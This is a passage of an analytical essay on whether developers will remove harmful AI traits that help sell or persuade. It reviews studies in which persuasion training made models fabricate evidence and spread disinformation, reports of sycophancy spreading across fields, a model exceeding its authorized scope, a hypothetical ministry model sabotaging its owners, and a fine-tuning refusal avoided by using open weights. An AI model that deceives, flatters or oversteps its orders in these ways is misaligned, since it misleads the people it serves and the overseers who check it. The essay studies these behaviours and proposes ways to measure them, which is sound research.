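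The method did not confine sycophancy. Models trained to flatter users in legal answers flattered them about as often in answers about finance, security and sport, whichever layers the researchers trained. Some traits may be much harder to confine than others, so a developer can't assume that a method that confines reckless advice will also confine flattery or deceit.

### Side effects and traits that produce the value

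Suppose a company trains a model to sell headphones, and the model starts lying about the product and insulting the company's staff. The insults are a side effect, and removing them wouldn't reduce sales, so the company will happily pay for the repair. The lies, however, may be a large part of why the headphones sell. If so, removing them would reduce the sales that the company trained the model to make, so the company has a reason to leave them alone or to avoid looking for them.

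The direct way to test whether the harmful behaviour contributes to sales is to remove it and measure sales again. Few experiments do this. Researchers have mostly measured whether performance and harm rise together, which is weaker evidence because training can strengthen a harmful habit that contributes nothing to performance.

El and Zou named their study "Moloch's Bargain" after this trade of alignment for competitive success. The simpler of their two training methods used only the messages that won over the simulated audience and the reasoning behind them. The other, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the competing messages. Each task used 1,024 examples for training and another 1,024 for testing.

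The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus the 50% expected if the two were tied.

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
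| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The models performed at least slightly better in all six cases and became less truthful in five. But the table is weak evidence that deception produced the gains, because Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no increase in sales, while Llama's posts became both more engaging and more accurate.

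The study's best-known figures make the trade-off look neater than it was, because the abstract combines results from different models or training methods. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the simpler training method and the deception figure from text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and method.

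The results also changed when El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of by biography. The competitive gains remained, and misrepresentation and populism still increased, by an average of 18.0% and 19.3% relative to the original models. Election disinformation showed no average increase, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Competition seems to push models toward some kinds of dishonesty, but which kinds depends on the audience.

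### Training a prosecutor to persuade

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect in a separate experiment, reported in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They built a game from criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to persuade another model, playing a juror, to convict. The prosecutor receives a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers can treat any claim about the evidence that the list does not support as a fabrication.

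They trained two small Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning on 1,121 cases. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the change in the juror's belief:

reward = final probability of conviction − initial probability

Against a stubborn juror, who starts at 10%, the smaller model raised the probability to 59% before training and 96% after. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The trained model fabricated something in nearly all games with a stubborn juror, compared with 73% of games with a neutral one. This is a bad sign for anyone training a model to win over an adversary, who would presumably be hard to persuade.

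The models trained as prosecutors also invented far more facts than before training when the researchers tested them in roles they had not been trained for, as estate agents and as nutritionists advising a patient. Training a model to invent evidence against a defendant may therefore lead it to give invented facts to someone it is supposed to help.

Wei's team labelled the strategies used in 8,800 games and correlated each with the juror's final belief. They first subtracted the differences between models, prompts and cases, since some defendants faced stronger evidence. The tactics most strongly associated with success included misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change its belief, but also several honest tactics, including logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training could settle on whichever was easiest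 to learn.

Wei and colleagues found that the best trade-off came from combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for dishonest ones. They still describe the trade-off as difficult. If honest persuasion can produce most of the sales, a company could give up the lying and lose only a modest share of them. But the juror was a language model, and some of the trained tactics, such as "I urge you to update your belief", may work much better on one than on a person.

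### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Customers can also demand a harmful trait. OpenAI rolled back one version of GPT-4o because it flattered users. Later, in August 2025, the company released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

The protests show that customers can become attached to a model whose warmth overlaps with a trait its developer has judged harmful. They are weaker evidence that customers want sycophancy itself. People were asking for a different version from the April update that OpenAI had rolled back, and some wanted it for other reasons, such as its writing style or work they had built around it. The people who complained were also not a representative sample of users.

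Still, OpenAI's reversal shows why such a trait is hard to remove. Users ask a company to fix a model that insults them, but some will object to fixing one that flatters them. A developer that judges success by users' approval would then conclude that the fix had made its product worse.

### What companies do when safety is costly

Recent decisions by AI companies give mixed evidence about whether they will accept losses because of misaligned behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Holding back a new flagship is expensive, so the decision is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a large loss for this reason.

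OpenAI gave up revenue to avoid a side effect that nobody wanted, since a model that exceeds its authority endangers both the company that runs it and its customers. It is unclear what a company would do if the same behaviour were the reason customers bought the model.

Anthropic's revised safety policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One can defend this change because a pause by one company may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But the condition matters most in a close race, when a developer would be under the greatest pressure to deploy a model it had not fully repaired.

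Suppliers can also refuse a fine-tuning job. OpenAI's service flagged and rejected El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election messages. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media, and they trained their main election models on open weights, where no supplier could stop them. A government could also use open weights to avoid a supplier's refusal.

### Separating ordered harm from unordered harm

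The usual definition of misalignment does not work for a military or political developer. If the developer trained a model to mislead an enemy's negotiators, a test that counts deceptive answers will count the trained skill as a fault. Leaving out the trained behaviour, as EMERGE's overall score does, would hide any deception of the developer's own side. The test has to record whom the model deceived and whether anyone ordered it to.

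| Person the model deals with | Deception when ordered | Deception without an order |
|---|---|---|
| A rival | The trained behaviour | The model exceeds its orders |
| The developer's own staff | Obedience to an improper order | Disloyalty |
| The public | Deliberate harm to outsiders | Spillover onto outsiders |

Wei's trial game suggests how to fill in the table:

1. Give the model a fixed set of facts and a task, such as negotiating a ceasefire or briefing a minister.
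2. Vary the person it is talking to and whether its orders permit deception, and keep everything else the same.
3. Count the claims that the facts do not support.
4. Compare each rate with that of a model trained on the same negotiations using honest tactics.

If training worked as the developer intended, the model should deceive more often only when ordered to deceive rivals. Suppose that kind of deception rises from 5% to 90%, while deception of staff without orders rises from 0.2% to 1%. An overall deception rate would hide the second increase, which may be more dangerous for the developer. Power-seeking could be measured the same way, by counting how often the model acquires access or resources that its orders don't cover.

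The briefings are worth testing even if the model is perfectly loyal. Wei's team gave their prosecutor models fabricated claims and asked whether they were true. Models from later in training were worse at recognizing the same fabrications, and they made more mistakes when they were asked in the middle of a trial. Training for persuasion had apparently made the models more willing to invent evidence and less able to tell that they had done so. A model like this might pass a false claim to its own commanders without intending to deceive them.

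Orders are also less clear in practice than in a test. A commander may tell a model to secure an advantage without saying how, and two officers may disagree afterwards about whether the order covered deceiving an ally. If the people who wrote the orders can't agree, a grader has no correct answer to check against. The developer would have to write narrower orders than it usually gives, or accept that some entries in the table are guesses.

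### The case that such a developer would want obedience

There is a good argument that a developer who seeks dominance would be unusually careful about spillover. An army has no use for a model that lies to headquarters, and a ruler has more to fear from a disloyal system than most companies do. In Schreiber and Goldstein's example, a ministry's model sabotages the ministry's own systems, and the ministry would badly want to repair it. It would also have the weights, checkpoints and training data, which an outside auditor often lacks, and probably the money to use them.

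The argument is right that a developer would put a lot of effort into removing disloyalty it knew about. But wanting an obedient model doesn't give it a way to get one, and the methods that best keep the trained behaviour are also the ones that may leave misalignment around the trained subject. A developer racing a rival also has less time to look for that misalignment. A ministry that believes it will lose the war without the model may accept a 1% risk that the model deceives the ministry's staff.

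Training a model for obedience could also teach it to flatter. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, flattery spread almost completely between fields. A model rewarded for pleasing its superiors might learn to tell them what they want to hear about the enemy's strength or the progress of a campaign. Nobody has tested this on a model trained for military loyalty, but such a model could mislead its superiors while passing every check for disloyalty.

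The argument also covers only harm to the developer. If the model becomes more willing to deceive foreign civilians, or voters who support another party, the developer suffers little of the harm and may not consider it a fault. El and Zou make a similar point about companies, which often leave the public to bear the costs of misleading products unless a court holds them liable. A developer who wanted to keep the harmful behaviour would first repair the model's disloyalty to the developer, which would make the model safer for the developer to use against other people.
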